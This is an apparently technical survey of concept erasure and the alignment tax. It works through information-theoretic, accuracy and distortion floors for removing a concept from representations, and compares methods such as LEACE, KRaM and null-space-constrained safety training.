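One bit of leakage lowers the floor by one bit, but it can lower the actual minimum loss by more. In the 90%/50% example, the minimum loss is 0.4 bits with no leakage and zero with 0.147 bits of leakage. A developer can reach any point on the line between these two by releasing Y for a random share of inputs and the three-segment Z for the rest. Along this line, each bit of leakage recovers about 2.7 bits of task information.

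Zhao and colleagues turn the same line into a test for whether a method is wasteful. A representation is certainly suboptimal if

I(Z;A) / I(Y;A) + H(Y|Z) / (d · H(A)) > 1.

If a representation of the example data leaks 0.05 bits and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y, the sum is 1.59, so a better representation exists. Mixing Y with the three-segment Z would leave only 0.264 bits of uncertainty at the same leakage, so the method is responsible for at least 0.236 bits of the loss.

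A limit on average leakage can still allow severe leaks about a few inputs. For example, if the groups are equally common, a Z that reveals the group for one input in a hundred and nothing about the others leaks only 0.01 bits on average. For this reason, Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund limit the leakage from each output separately in a second 2022 paper on privacy and utility.

### A floor in accuracy

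Most experiments report accuracy instead of bits. The corresponding lower bound on lost accuracy comes from research on fairness in machine learning, which often requires a classifier's predictions to be statistically independent of a group attribute such as gender. This requirement is called demographic parity or statistical parity, and any classifier that receives only a perfectly erased Z satisfies it.

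Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the error rates of two groups sum to at least the total variation distance between their label distributions. This distance, d, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities for each label. For a yes-or-no task, d is the difference between the two groups' rates of Y = 1.

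The proof first shows that each group's error rate is at least the distance between the distributions of its labels and its predictions. For example, if 90% of a group's labels are 1 and a classifier outputs 1 for 70% of the group, it must be wrong on at least 20% of the group. Since the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the triangle inequality implies that the two distances add up to at least d.

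In the example, the two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.4, and with equal groups the overall error is at least 20%. A classifier that outputs 1 for 90% of each group can be right about everyone in group 0 and wrong about 40% of group 1. One that outputs 1 for 70% of each can have an error rate of 20% in both. The overall error is the same, but the cost falls on different people. (Always answering 1 gives 70% accuracy with no information at all, so an erased representation can improve on that by at most 10 points.)

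For unequal groups, the overall error weights each group's error rate by its share of the inputs. It is smallest when all the unavoidable errors fall on the smaller group, so

overall accuracy ≤ 1 − (the smaller group's share) × d.

The table compares the yardsticks when X determines both the task and the concept:

| Rates of Y = 1 in groups 0 and 1 | Share of group 1 | Least overall error | I(Y;A), in bits | Least possible loss, in bits |
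|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.147 | 0.4 |
| 90% and 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.062 | 0.188 |
| 70% and 70% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the overall accuracy could still be 96%, but only if the classifier mislabels 40% of the minority group. Zhao and Gordon point out that a low overall error can hide a large error on the minority group. At least one group has an error rate of d/2 or more, however a developer distributes the errors.

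Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, showed that a classifier can keep the loss of accuracy to this minimum if the input and the group together determine the label. Their result covers any number of groups and labels. The best classifier gives every group the same distribution of predictions, chosen to be as close as possible on average to the groups' label distributions. For three equally common groups in which 90%, 70% and 50% of the labels are 1, it predicts 1 for 70% of each group and has an overall error of 13.3%.

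Numerical prediction tasks have a similar lower bound on error. Zhao and colleagues prove that after a concept A is perfectly erased, the mean squared error in predicting Y is at least the variance of Y times the squared correlation between Y and A. If the correlation is 0.5, the error is therefore at least a quarter of the variance of Y. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) derives bounds on the sum of the two groups' errors and gives cases where the sum meets them exactly.

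### Leakage and probe accuracy

Zhao and Gordon show that when erasure is incomplete, the sum of the error rates is at least d − t, where t is the total variation distance between the distributions of Z in the two groups. If the groups are equally common, the best possible probe predicts the group with accuracy 1/2 + t/2, so each percentage point of probe accuracy above chance reduces the lower bound on overall error by one point. In the example, a probe accuracy of 55% reduces the bound from 20% to 15%, and an accuracy of 70% reduces it to zero. The best probe reaches exactly 70% when Z is a perfect copy of Y.

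The calculation requires the accuracy of the best possible probe. If an experimenter trains a weak probe that reaches only 52% accuracy when a stronger one would reach 60%, the formula gives a minimum loss of 18% when the correct figure is 10%. Some of the loss caused by a poor removal method would then look unavoidable.

### When labels are noisy

The lower bound applies to the total error after erasure, not to the increase in error. The two are equal if a classifier could have made no errors before erasure, but real labels are rarely that predictable. Xian and colleagues use two examples with equally common groups to show how much the total and the increase can differ.

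In one example with two equally large groups, the label Y is always 1 in the first group and a fair coin flip in the second, which nothing in the input predicts. The distance between the groups is 0.5, so the overall error after erasure is at least 25%. Erasure loses no accuracy here, because always answering 1 gives an error of 25% and no classifier can do better even if it knows the group. But erasure does remove the only available information about Y, 0.311 bits, which matters to a user who needs calibrated probabilities.

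In the other example, a third of the labels are 1 in both groups, so d and I(Y;A) are zero. The input determines the label in the first group but is unrelated to it in the second. The best unrestricted classifier makes no errors in the first group and always predicts 0 in the second, for an overall error of 16.7%. Only members of the first group receive a 1, so the classifier's predictions carry information about the group. Under demographic parity, the lowest possible error is 22.2%, which is 5.6 points higher even though the groups have identical label rates.

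Zhao and Gordon tested their bound on income data from the 1994 US census, with gender as the concept. In these data 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000, so d is 0.197. They trained a neural network to predict income while training a second to predict gender from the first network's internal features, and penalized the first when the second succeeded.

| Strength of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
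|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The results are consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not explain why the error rose. The sum was already 0.275 before any penalty, well above the floor of 0.197 for perfect parity. Much of the increase at the strongest setting was also avoidable. Since women made up about a third of the data, always predicting a low income would have been wrong for 24.6% of people. Predicting a low income for a random eighth of people, and using the network trained with a penalty of 5 for the rest, would have reduced the gap to the same 0.028 with an error of about 17.6%. At least 2.5 of the 4.4 points of accuracy lost therefore came from the training method.

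### Biased labels and the choice of population

Critics object that these results assume agreement with the recorded labels is worth preserving. In a loan example from *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), someone has deliberately labeled creditworthy applicants as likely to default. A classifier that reproduces these false labels gains accuracy by the usual measure. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false because both are measured on data that researchers assume to be biased.

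Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) formalize the objection in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They prove that even if a classifier shows a trade-off on the given dataset, there are always "ideal" distributions on which the same classifier achieves the best possible fairness and accuracy together. The proof does not establish that an ideal distribution describes the real world, which is a factual question about each dataset.

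Some experiments can answer that question because they have a second, more trustworthy set of labels. *ABCFair* (2024) trained classifiers on biased labels from a school performance dataset that also contains unbiased ones. As fairness increased, accuracy fell on the biased labels but rose on the unbiased ones. In a simulation in *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fair decision rule scored lower than an unfair one on the proxy labels and about the same on the true labels.

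In the 90%/50% example, suppose those are the recorded rates but the true rate is 70% in both groups. A classifier that reproduces every recorded label gets the true label wrong for at least 20% of inputs. One that predicts every true label is independent of the group, but its accuracy on the recorded labels is at most 80%. The minimum error for a classifier independent of the group is therefore 20% on the recorded labels and zero on the true ones.

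The objection does not affect the theorem, which gives the minimum error for a given joint distribution of labels and groups, whether or not the labels are right. If the true rates also differ between groups, as with a disease that is more common in one sex, more accurate labels change the minimum error but do not bring it to zero.

The floor also depends on the population, which developers can change in their training data. Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting the examples so that the groups have equal label rates. If the weights bring both groups in the example to a label rate of 70%, a copy of Y is independent of the group and the floor is zero. But if the developer applies that representation to the original population, a probe can again predict the group with 70% accuracy. The relevant floor is the one for the population in which the concept has to stay hidden.

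## The least a representation must be changed

Bits and accuracy measure what someone can learn from an erased representation. Squared distortion measures how far the erasure function moves each vector. This distance matters most when a developer edits a representation inside a model, because the later layers were trained on the original vectors and may work poorly on vectors far from them, even if the edit destroys little information.

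### Rate-distortion theory

Rate-distortion theory is about how few bits can describe data within a given error. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the minimum mutual information I(X;Z) over all mappings from X to Z, including random ones, whose mean squared error is at most D. For a single Gaussian number with variance σ², R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D). If the variance is 1, a mean squared error of 0.25 takes 1 bit, and each further bit cuts the error to a quarter.

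R(D) is a lower bound on the number of bits, regardless of what those bits reveal. In 1983 the information theorist Hirosuke Yamamoto added a secret that correlates with the data and that the receiver must not learn. Each code then has a rate, a distortion and an equivocation, which is the uncertainty about the secret that remains after seeing Z. If the secret is a concept A, the equivocation is H(A|Z) = H(A) − I(Z;A), and perfect erasure keeps it at its maximum, H(A). The problem is to find which combinations of rate, distortion and equivocation a code can achieve.

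*Utility and Privacy of Data Sources* (2010) applies this to releasing databases and proves that the best possible trade-off between usefulness and privacy is the set of achievable pairs of distortion and equivocation. *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases* (2011) develops the same approach. The problem resembles the privacy funnel, except that the usefulness requirement is a small error instead of a number of bits.

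Suppose X and the concept A are Gaussian variables, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If someone can reconstruct X from Z with mean squared error D, they can predict A with mean squared error 0.64D + 0.36. By the rate-distortion function for A, Z must then contain at least ½ log₂(1/(0.64D + 0.36)) bits about A. Adding Gaussian noise to X achieves this minimum.

| Error in reconstructing X | Least bits about X | Least leakage about A, in bits |
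|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing the average every time gives an error of 1. To erase A perfectly in this example, a mapping whose only input is X must therefore make it impossible to predict X with a lower error.

### Unlearning as selective compression

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, treat the removal of a concept, which they call feature unlearning, as a generalization of rate-distortion theory. They look for the Z that minimizes

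(1 − λ) · (cost to the task) + λ · I(Z;A),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much leakage counts. If the unwanted variable A is X itself and the cost is squared distortion, this becomes the ordinary compression problem. Compression penalizes every bit about X, whereas feature unlearning penalizes only the bits about the concept.

They use an unusual measure of usefulness, I(Y;Z,A), which scores Z by how well it predicts the task Y when combined with the true concept label A, even though Z itself must not reveal A. They chose it because, when Y correlates with A, rewarding I(Y;Z) partly rewards the leakage that the other term penalizes. But this measure also hides the loss on correlated tasks. In the extreme case where Y is the concept, every Z gets the maximum score, even though a user who has only Z can predict Y no better than chance.

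Xu and Strohmer prove that if Z must be fully independent of A and each group's vectors follow a continuous distribution, one solution is optimal for every task. This solution moves each group's vectors onto a common distribution, the Wasserstein barycenter.

### The Wasserstein barycenter

The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The barycenter of several groups is a kind of average of their distributions. It is the distribution with the smallest total squared Wasserstein distance to them, with each group weighted by its share of the inputs.

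Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, illustrate the idea with two groups of two numbers, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The matching that changes the values least pairs the low values, 1 with 2, and the high values, 4 with 3. Replacing each pair by its average gives both groups the values 1.5 and 3.5. Every point moves by 0.5, so the squared distortion is 0.25. Pairing 1 with 3 and 4 with 2 would also make the groups identical, at 2 and 3, but every point would move by 1, making the squared distortion four times as high.

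Someone who knows the group can reverse either matching. For example, 1.5 in the first group can only have been 1. The same holds for continuous groups, where anyone with Z and A can recover X exactly, so the barycenter is optimal by the measure in the 2025 paper. The barycenter is also the kind of variable that the functional representation lemma shows to exist, but so is the output of any reversible map that sends each group onto the same distribution. The barycenter differs from the others only in moving the points least.

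### Deriving the floor

The 2022 paper proves the minimum for predictions, and the same argument works for representations. Under perfect erasure, Z has the same distribution, Q, in every group. By the definition of the Wasserstein distance, the mean squared distance that the erasure function moves a group's points is at least the squared Wasserstein distance from that group's distribution to Q. The distortion is therefore at least the average of these squared Wasserstein distances, weighted by the groups' shares. The barycenter is the Q that minimizes this average.

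For two groups the result is a short formula. Let their shares be p and 1 − p, let W be the Wasserstein distance between them, and let s and t be their distances to Q. By the triangle inequality, s + t is at least W. The weighted average ps² + (1 − p)t² is then smallest when s = (1 − p)W and t = pW, so

squared distortion ≥ p(1 − p)W².

Moving both groups to the barycenter achieves this minimum. Each point of the first group moves a fraction 1 − p of the way toward its partner in the second, and the partner moves the rest of the way. If the groups are equal in size, all points move halfway and the minimum is W²/4. If one group has only 10% of the inputs, its points move 90% of the way and the minimum falls to 0.09W². The minimum change needed to erase a rare concept is therefore small by this measure, as it is in bits.

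The floor holds for every erasure function, including random ones and ones that receive the concept label. It also holds for a decoder's reconstruction of X, which depends only on Z and is therefore also independent of A. If the groups are very close together, however, the floor is a poor measure of the information lost. Two groups of equal size at exactly 0 and 0.001 have a floor of 0.00000025, although erasing the concept destroys a full bit.

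The minimum squared distortion needed to reduce the distance between the two groups from W to w is p(1 − p)(W − w)². Halving the distance therefore takes a quarter of the squared distortion that full erasure requires. Xu and Strohmer prove a general version for any number of groups, in which the best method moves every point part of the way along its straight path to the barycenter.

W² is the squared distance between the groups' averages plus the squared Wasserstein distance that remains after shifting both groups to the same average. For one-dimensional Gaussians, this equals the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If two equally sized Gaussian groups have means 2 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 3, W² is 4 + 4 = 8 and the floor is 2. Half of the floor comes from aligning the averages and half from matching the spreads.

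Computing a barycenter exactly is NP-hard in general. The 2022 paper therefore proposes an affine approximation, which shifts and linearly stretches each group so that all groups have the same averages and covariances. The approximation is exact when the groups are Gaussian. Otherwise, it hides the concept only from methods that rely on averages and covariances.

### How LEACE works

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, has a more limited goal. It derives the smallest edit that removes everything a linear probe could learn about the concept. It considers affine functions of X, which multiply the vector by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. These functions do not take the label as input.

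As with the corners of the square, a linear probe trained in the usual way, with a convex loss, can't beat a constant guess when the group averages are equal. Its average loss is at least what it would be if every vector were replaced by its group's average, which here is the same for every group. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the averages differ, a probe trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, can beat a constant guess. When the averages are equal, every coordinate of the representation also has zero covariance with the concept.

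Many affine functions equalize the averages. LEACE finds the one with the least squared distortion in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from the vector.
2. Whiten the result, which means rotating and rescaling the space so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate.
3. Find the part of the whitened vector that lies along the directions correlated with the concept.
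4. Convert that part back to the original scale and subtract it from the original vector.

The function is r(x) = x − S⁺ΠS(x − μ), where μ is the overall average, S whitens, Π projects onto the directions correlated with the concept, and S⁺ undoes the whitening. It minimizes every squared distance that comes from an inner product, including the ordinary one, so the developer does not have to choose how to weight the coordinates.

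Whitening matters because it lets LEACE use other coordinates to preserve information that erasure would otherwise remove. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 or −1, depending on the group, plus random noise with variance 1, and the second coordinate records the noise alone. Setting the first coordinate to its average changes the representation by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with a copy of the second, which removes the +1 or −1 but keeps the noise. This reduces the mean squared distance to 1, which equals the barycenter floor.

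A concept with k categories takes up at most k − 1 directions. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE reduced the number of independent dimensions by 17. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common tag.

LEACE can be used to remove a concept from a whole network by fitting it at the first layer, passing the edited vectors to the second layer, fitting it again there, and continuing to the last layer. Fitting all layers on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

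### The barycenter and LEACE on the same data

Suppose two equally common groups of single numbers are each Gaussian with variance 1, with means −1 and +1. Shifting the first group right by 2 turns it into the second, so W² is 4 and the floor is 1. The barycenter map reaches this floor by adding 1 to every point in the first group and subtracting 1 from every point in the second.

LEACE moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. The data has only one dimension, which correlates with the concept, so LEACE sends every input to 0. The variance of the combined data is 2, of which 1 comes from the gap between the groups and 1 from the spread within them. LEACE removes both, while the barycenter map removes only the gap.

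The difference arises because the barycenter map uses the label. The two groups overlap, and even the best probe identifies the group only 84% of the time, so x alone does not always determine which way to shift it. EleutherAI, a research organization that contributed to LEACE, derived a version that uses the label. For two groups, it shifts each group so that its average matches the overall average. In this example, it is identical to the barycenter map, so the size of the change is also 1.

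EleutherAI also derived the least-squares edit against linear probes when the edit can be any function of X alone, affine or not. This edit estimates the probability of each group from x and uses that estimate in place of the label. With two groups, the mean squared change under each of the three edits is p(1 − p)|δ|² divided by the share of the label's variance that the edit can predict, where δ is the difference between the group averages and |δ| is its length.

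| Edit | What predicts the label | Share of its variance predicted | Squared distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE with labels | The label itself | 1 | 1 |
| Free-form LEACE | The best function of x | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| LEACE | The best linear function of x | 0.5 | 2 |

Perfect erasure requires equal averages, so in this example any perfect erasure function that sees only x must also change the representation by at least 1.82. A constant output achieves perfect erasure with a change of 2. The barycenter's change of 1 is therefore impossible to match without the label, and LEACE's change is at most 10% above the minimum.

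LEACE does much worse relative to the barycenter when the gap between the means is small. If the means are 0.2 apart, the smallest possible change is 0.01, but LEACE still moves every point to the average, a change of 1.01. If a linear function of the representation predicts the label almost perfectly, LEACE changes the representation hardly more than the version with labels does. Such a function is more likely to exist for a vector of 768 numbers than for a single number.

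An edit can move a representation further than another edit does and still preserve more information. The two groups are mirror images around 0, so releasing |x| hides the group perfectly and loses only the sign of x. This gives a squared distortion of 4, while a constant output of 0 loses all information about x but has a squared distortion of only 2. Adding a decoder does not make |x| score better than the constant, because the best reconstruction of x from |x|, by squared error, is 0 for every input.

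### What using the label costs

Applying the barycenter map to new inputs requires each input's concept label, or a representation from which a classifier can predict the label without error. Collecting the labels may be a privacy risk. Xu and Strohmer point out that methods that correct a model's predictions afterwards need each new person's sensitive information until the last step.

Even when the erasure uses the label, a user who receives only Z loses accuracy on tasks correlated with the label. In the example with means of −1 and +1, suppose the task is to predict whether x was positive. Z and the label together determine the answer, but a user with only Z has to guess whenever Z lies between −1 and 1. This happens for 68.3% of inputs, so the best possible accuracy is 65.9%, which is also the most that Zhao and Gordon's theorem allows on this task after any perfect erasure.

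Using the label can also backfire if the edit doesn't make the full distributions equal. Suppose all the data are whole numbers and the group averages differ by 0.2. LEACE with labels adds 0.1 to one group and subtracts 0.1 from the other. The averages now match, but the decimals reveal the group of every input. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited with labels often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the concept, because its output depends only on X.

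### What LEACE leaves behind

LEACE protects only against linear probes, so it can change a representation less than full erasure requires. The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} both average 2.5, so LEACE changes nothing, although a probe that measures the distance from 2.5 can identify the group every time. Full erasure requires a mean squared change of at least 0.25.

LEACE and full erasure can also change a representation by the same amount but give different protection. Suppose the Gaussian example has a second, independent coordinate, with an average of 0 in both groups but a standard deviation of 1 in one and 3 in the other. The minimum change needed for full erasure rises from 1 to 2. LEACE also makes a change of 2, but only to the first coordinate, so a nonlinear probe can still identify the group from the second with 74% accuracy.

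Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find what to remove. The barycenter floor is the minimum distance the representation must move, but the map that reaches it may be impossible to compute in practice.

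### The coding rate in FaRM and KRaM

FaRM and KRaM, two of the nonlinear methods that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared with perfect erasure functions, also use a formula from rate-distortion theory. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced KRaM. For n vectors with m numbers each, stacked as the rows of a matrix Z, the coding rate is

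R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (m/(nε²)) ZZᵀ).

The formula approximates the number of bits per vector needed to describe a set of Gaussian vectors to within an error determined by ε. For single numbers with variance 1 and ε² = 0.25, it gives ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits, slightly more than the exact value of 1. It also measures how much space the vectors fill, so its value rises when they spread out in more directions and falls when they are squeezed together.

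KRaM trains a neural network to spread out vectors that share a concept label. It multiplies each entry of ZZᵀ by the similarity of the two inputs' labels. For a categorical concept, the similarity is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise, so the total rate is the sum of the rates for each group of inputs with the same label. As the members of a group move apart, the distance between two vectors stops indicating whether they have the same label. FaRM, an earlier method, applies a rate-distortion objective to categorical concepts, while KRaM also handles continuous ones, such as a toxicity score.

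Spreading the groups is not enough. If the whole space expands with them, they can remain separate, and if everything collapses to a point, the concept disappears along with all other information. KRaM therefore fixes the length of every vector and penalizes changes in the total rate R(Z) from its value b before erasure. The network maximizes

(rate within the groups) − λ|R(Z) − b|.

This is a training objective and gives no lower bound on the loss. The rate-distortion function R(D) is a minimum over all possible mappings, whereas the coding rate describes one particular set of vectors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the rate within the groups is at least R(Z) and at most (n/2) log₂(1 + m/(nε²)). These bounds limit how high the training score can go, and the upper bound is the same for every concept, but neither establishes how much information about X must be lost.

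Keeping the coding rate R(Z) constant also does not ensure that information survives. Randomly shuffling the vectors among the inputs leaves the coding rate unchanged but destroys the connection between inputs and their vectors. The KRaM paper therefore measures retention separately, as the average share of an input's nearest neighbors that remain among its nearest neighbors after erasure.

A high score does not guarantee erasure either. For example, suppose eight inputs lie at the corners of a regular octagon centered on the origin, and neighboring corners have opposite labels. The inputs in each label group are spread equally in all directions, so both the rate within the groups and the total rate are as high as they can be for vectors of this length in two dimensions. Leaving the octagon unchanged is therefore optimal for KRaM's objective, although a nonlinear probe can read every label.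 LEACE also leaves it unchanged, because the two groups have the same average. If the corners are at distance 1 from the center, perfect erasure requires a squared distortion of at least 0.146. The barycenter map achieves this minimum by pairing neighboring corners and moving both corners in each pair to their midpoint.

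## When a concept shares directions with a capability

Two edits that move a representation equally far can do very different amounts of damage, because one may move it in a direction that the model also uses for something else. Many researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a language model encodes a concept as a direction. The strength of the concept in an input is then the inner product ⟨v, x⟩ of the representation x with a fixed vector v of length 1. A capability can also have a direction, the one in which a small shift of the representation raises the capability score fastest. If the two directions are perpendicular, a developer can make small changes to the concept without affecting the capability.

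In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) uses this assumption as the basis for a theory of the capability lost through safety training. The concept here is safety, for example a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### The tax rate and the frontier

Let v be the safety direction, and let the capability subspace contain every linear combination of the capability directions. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the projection of v onto this subspace. It is 0 when v is perpendicular to every capability direction and 1 when v lies inside the subspace. The principal angle α is the smallest angle between v and any vector in the subspace, and τ = cos²α. With a single capability direction c, the rate is ⟨v, c⟩², so an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5² = 0.25.

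Safety training shifts the representation by some vector δ. Training usually penalizes departures from the original model, which Young represents as a limit B on the length of δ. The safety gain is ⟨v, δ⟩ and the capability change is ⟨c, δ⟩. The largest safety gain for a given capability change ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

The formula follows from splitting the shift into a part along c and a part perpendicular to c. The part along c must equal ΔC, and it contributes ΔC cos α to safety. By Pythagoras, the perpendicular part can be at most √(B² − ΔC²) long. It helps safety most when it points along the component of v perpendicular to c, which has length sin α, so it contributes at most √(B² − ΔC²) sin α. A shift built this way reaches the limit, so the formula describes the true frontier, which is part of an ellipse.

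If the capability must stay unchanged (ΔC = 0), the available safety gain is B sin α. When α is 60 degrees, this is 0.866B, which is 13.4% less than the possible safety gain. With several capabilities, the same argument gives B√(1 − τ).

Even when the tax rate is low, training that ignores the capability subspace can move the representation noticeably within it. If τ is 0.01, the free gain is 0.995B. Training straight along v gains the remaining 0.5%, but it also moves the representation by B√τ = 0.1B within the capability subspace.

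### Losses and shared gains

Squaring the overlap discards its sign. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees have the same tax rate but opposite consequences:

| | 60 degrees | 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap ⟨v, c⟩ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tax rate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Largest safety gain with the capability unchanged | 0.866B | 0.866B |
| Capability change at the maximum safety gain, B | +0.5B | −0.5B |

At 60 degrees, the shift that is best for safety also improves the capability. At 120 degrees, the developer has to choose between them, and each additional loss of capability adds less safety. Giving up 0.1B of capability raises the safety gain from 0.866B to 0.912B, while giving up the full 0.5B raises it only to B.

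Young acknowledges in a corollary on "negative tax" that safety and capability can improve together, but overlooks this elsewhere. The paper calls an angle of zero an unavoidable tradeoff, but at that angle its formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so the two rise together. The tradeoff is unavoidable at 180 degrees. Young also predicts that each capability's loss will be proportional to its tax rate, which is the square of the overlap. This cannot hold for capabilities that improve, and for the others the formula makes the loss proportional to the overlap itself.

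With several capabilities, the tax rate can be 1 even when no capability has to get worse. Suppose one capability direction is perpendicular to v, and a second is tilted 10 degrees from the first toward v. Separately, their rates are 0 and 0.03. Together they span a plane that contains v, so the joint rate is 1 and the free gain is zero. But a shift along v leaves the first capability unchanged and improves the second. The free gain is zero only because the formula requires every capability to stay exactly the same.

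The sign of the relationship may also vary between models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared models' scores on a reasoning test and a truthfulness test. The correlation was −0.989 across eight Pythia models, but above 0.78 among larger models from the Llama, Falcon and OPT families. This evidence is indirect because it compares scores across models and doesn't measure the angle between directions inside any one model.

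### Deleting a whole direction

Young's theory covers small shifts and uses their average over all inputs. Erasure instead removes each representation's entire component along v, or sets it to the average. Setting it to the average moves some representations one way and some the other, so the average shift is zero. A calculation based on the average shift would therefore give zero capability loss, however much information this erasure destroyed.

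The squared projection is still the right measure in a simple case of erasure. Suppose the coordinates of x are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and the task is to predict the number ⟨c, x⟩. After the component along v is erased, the best linear prediction has a mean squared error of cos²α, which is a quarter of the variance when α is 60 degrees. This error equals the earlier lower bound for numerical tasks, the variance times the squared correlation between task and concept, because the correlation here is cos α. The sign of cos α doesn't matter, since a probe cannot use a deleted component whichever way it points.

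If the coordinates are correlated or have unequal variances, the correlation between ⟨v, x⟩ and ⟨c, x⟩ replaces cos α. Perpendicular directions can then carry overlapping information, so a right angle does not guarantee that erasure is harmless.

### Irreducible and packing overlap

Young divides the tax rate into an irreducible part, τ₀, and a packing part. The irreducible part comes from overlaps that the best representation would have even with unlimited width, because of how the data and tasks are related. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation, such as modeling the reader's beliefs. The packing part arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so unrelated features cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

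The squared inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 1/d, because a unit vector's squared coordinates add up to 1 and randomness favors none of them. If there are m′ capabilities unrelated to safety, and their directions are random, then

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d.

With 100 unrelated capabilities in 4,096 dimensions, the packing part is 0.024, which reduces the free gain by only 1.2%. Doubling the width halves the packing part. If another capability has an intrinsic overlap of 0.5 with safety, the total rate is about 0.27, and extra width can reduce it only to 0.25.

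The packing part does not shrink if the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to the width. With 200 of them in 8,192 dimensions, it is still 0.024. Once there are as many independent capability directions as dimensions, they fill the whole space and the tax rate is 1. The result therefore depends on whether arithmetic, for example, counts as one capability or fifty, and the theory has no rule for counting capabilities.

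Neither part is a lower bound for every method. The packing part is an average over random arrangements, and a model with 4,096 dimensions can make the safety direction perpendicular to all 100 capability directions while other features overlap. Extra width cannot reduce the irreducible part, but different training data or a different objective could change it.

### Safety training in the null space

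A developer can try to improve safety without losing capability by blocking any update that would affect protected abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reinforcement learning method called NSPO. The method runs 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and coding data through the model and records the input vectors to each weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. Training may then change W only by a matrix Δ for which ΔK = 0, so (W + Δ)K = WK and the outputs for the recorded vectors stay the same.

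For example, if the third coordinate is zero in every recorded vector, training can freely change the weights that multiply it. Real data rarely leave a direction completely unused, so NSPO also allows changes in directions that the recorded vectors hardly use, which makes the protection approximate.

Niu and colleagues trained two models on about 11,000 safety examples. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most general abilities hardly changed:

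| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 23.2 | 22.5 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
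| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.7 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

Young cites losses of up to 2.67% from NSPO on mathematics and coding. Niu and colleagues mention that figure but do not link it to those subjects, and their scores do not support the link. Their largest drop was 2.9 points, in instruction following, and no mathematics or coding score fell by more than 0.7 points.

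Other methods caused the large losses in mathematics. One of them, W-DOOR, also reduced Qwen's harmful answers on HarmBench to 0.5%, but its GSM8K score fell from 81.7% to 57.9%. Judged by HarmBench alone, that whole loss was avoidable, although W-DOOR was somewhat safer than NSPO on SORRY-Bench. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports a similar spread among methods for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Ordinary fine-tuning lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the paper's own method kept them within about 7 points of the original scores.

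In the theory, a shift perpendicular to the capabilities does not reduce them at any value of the tax rate τ, so NSPO's small losses do not support Young's inference that τ is small in current models. A high τ would appear as a smaller safety gain. Niu and colleagues found this effect when they built the projection from 2,000 samples instead of 500. General abilities held up better but safety got worse, which they attribute to the smaller null space. Young also says that the theory's fit to earlier results is retrospective, and that any geometric model with an angle-dependent tradeoff would fit them equally well.

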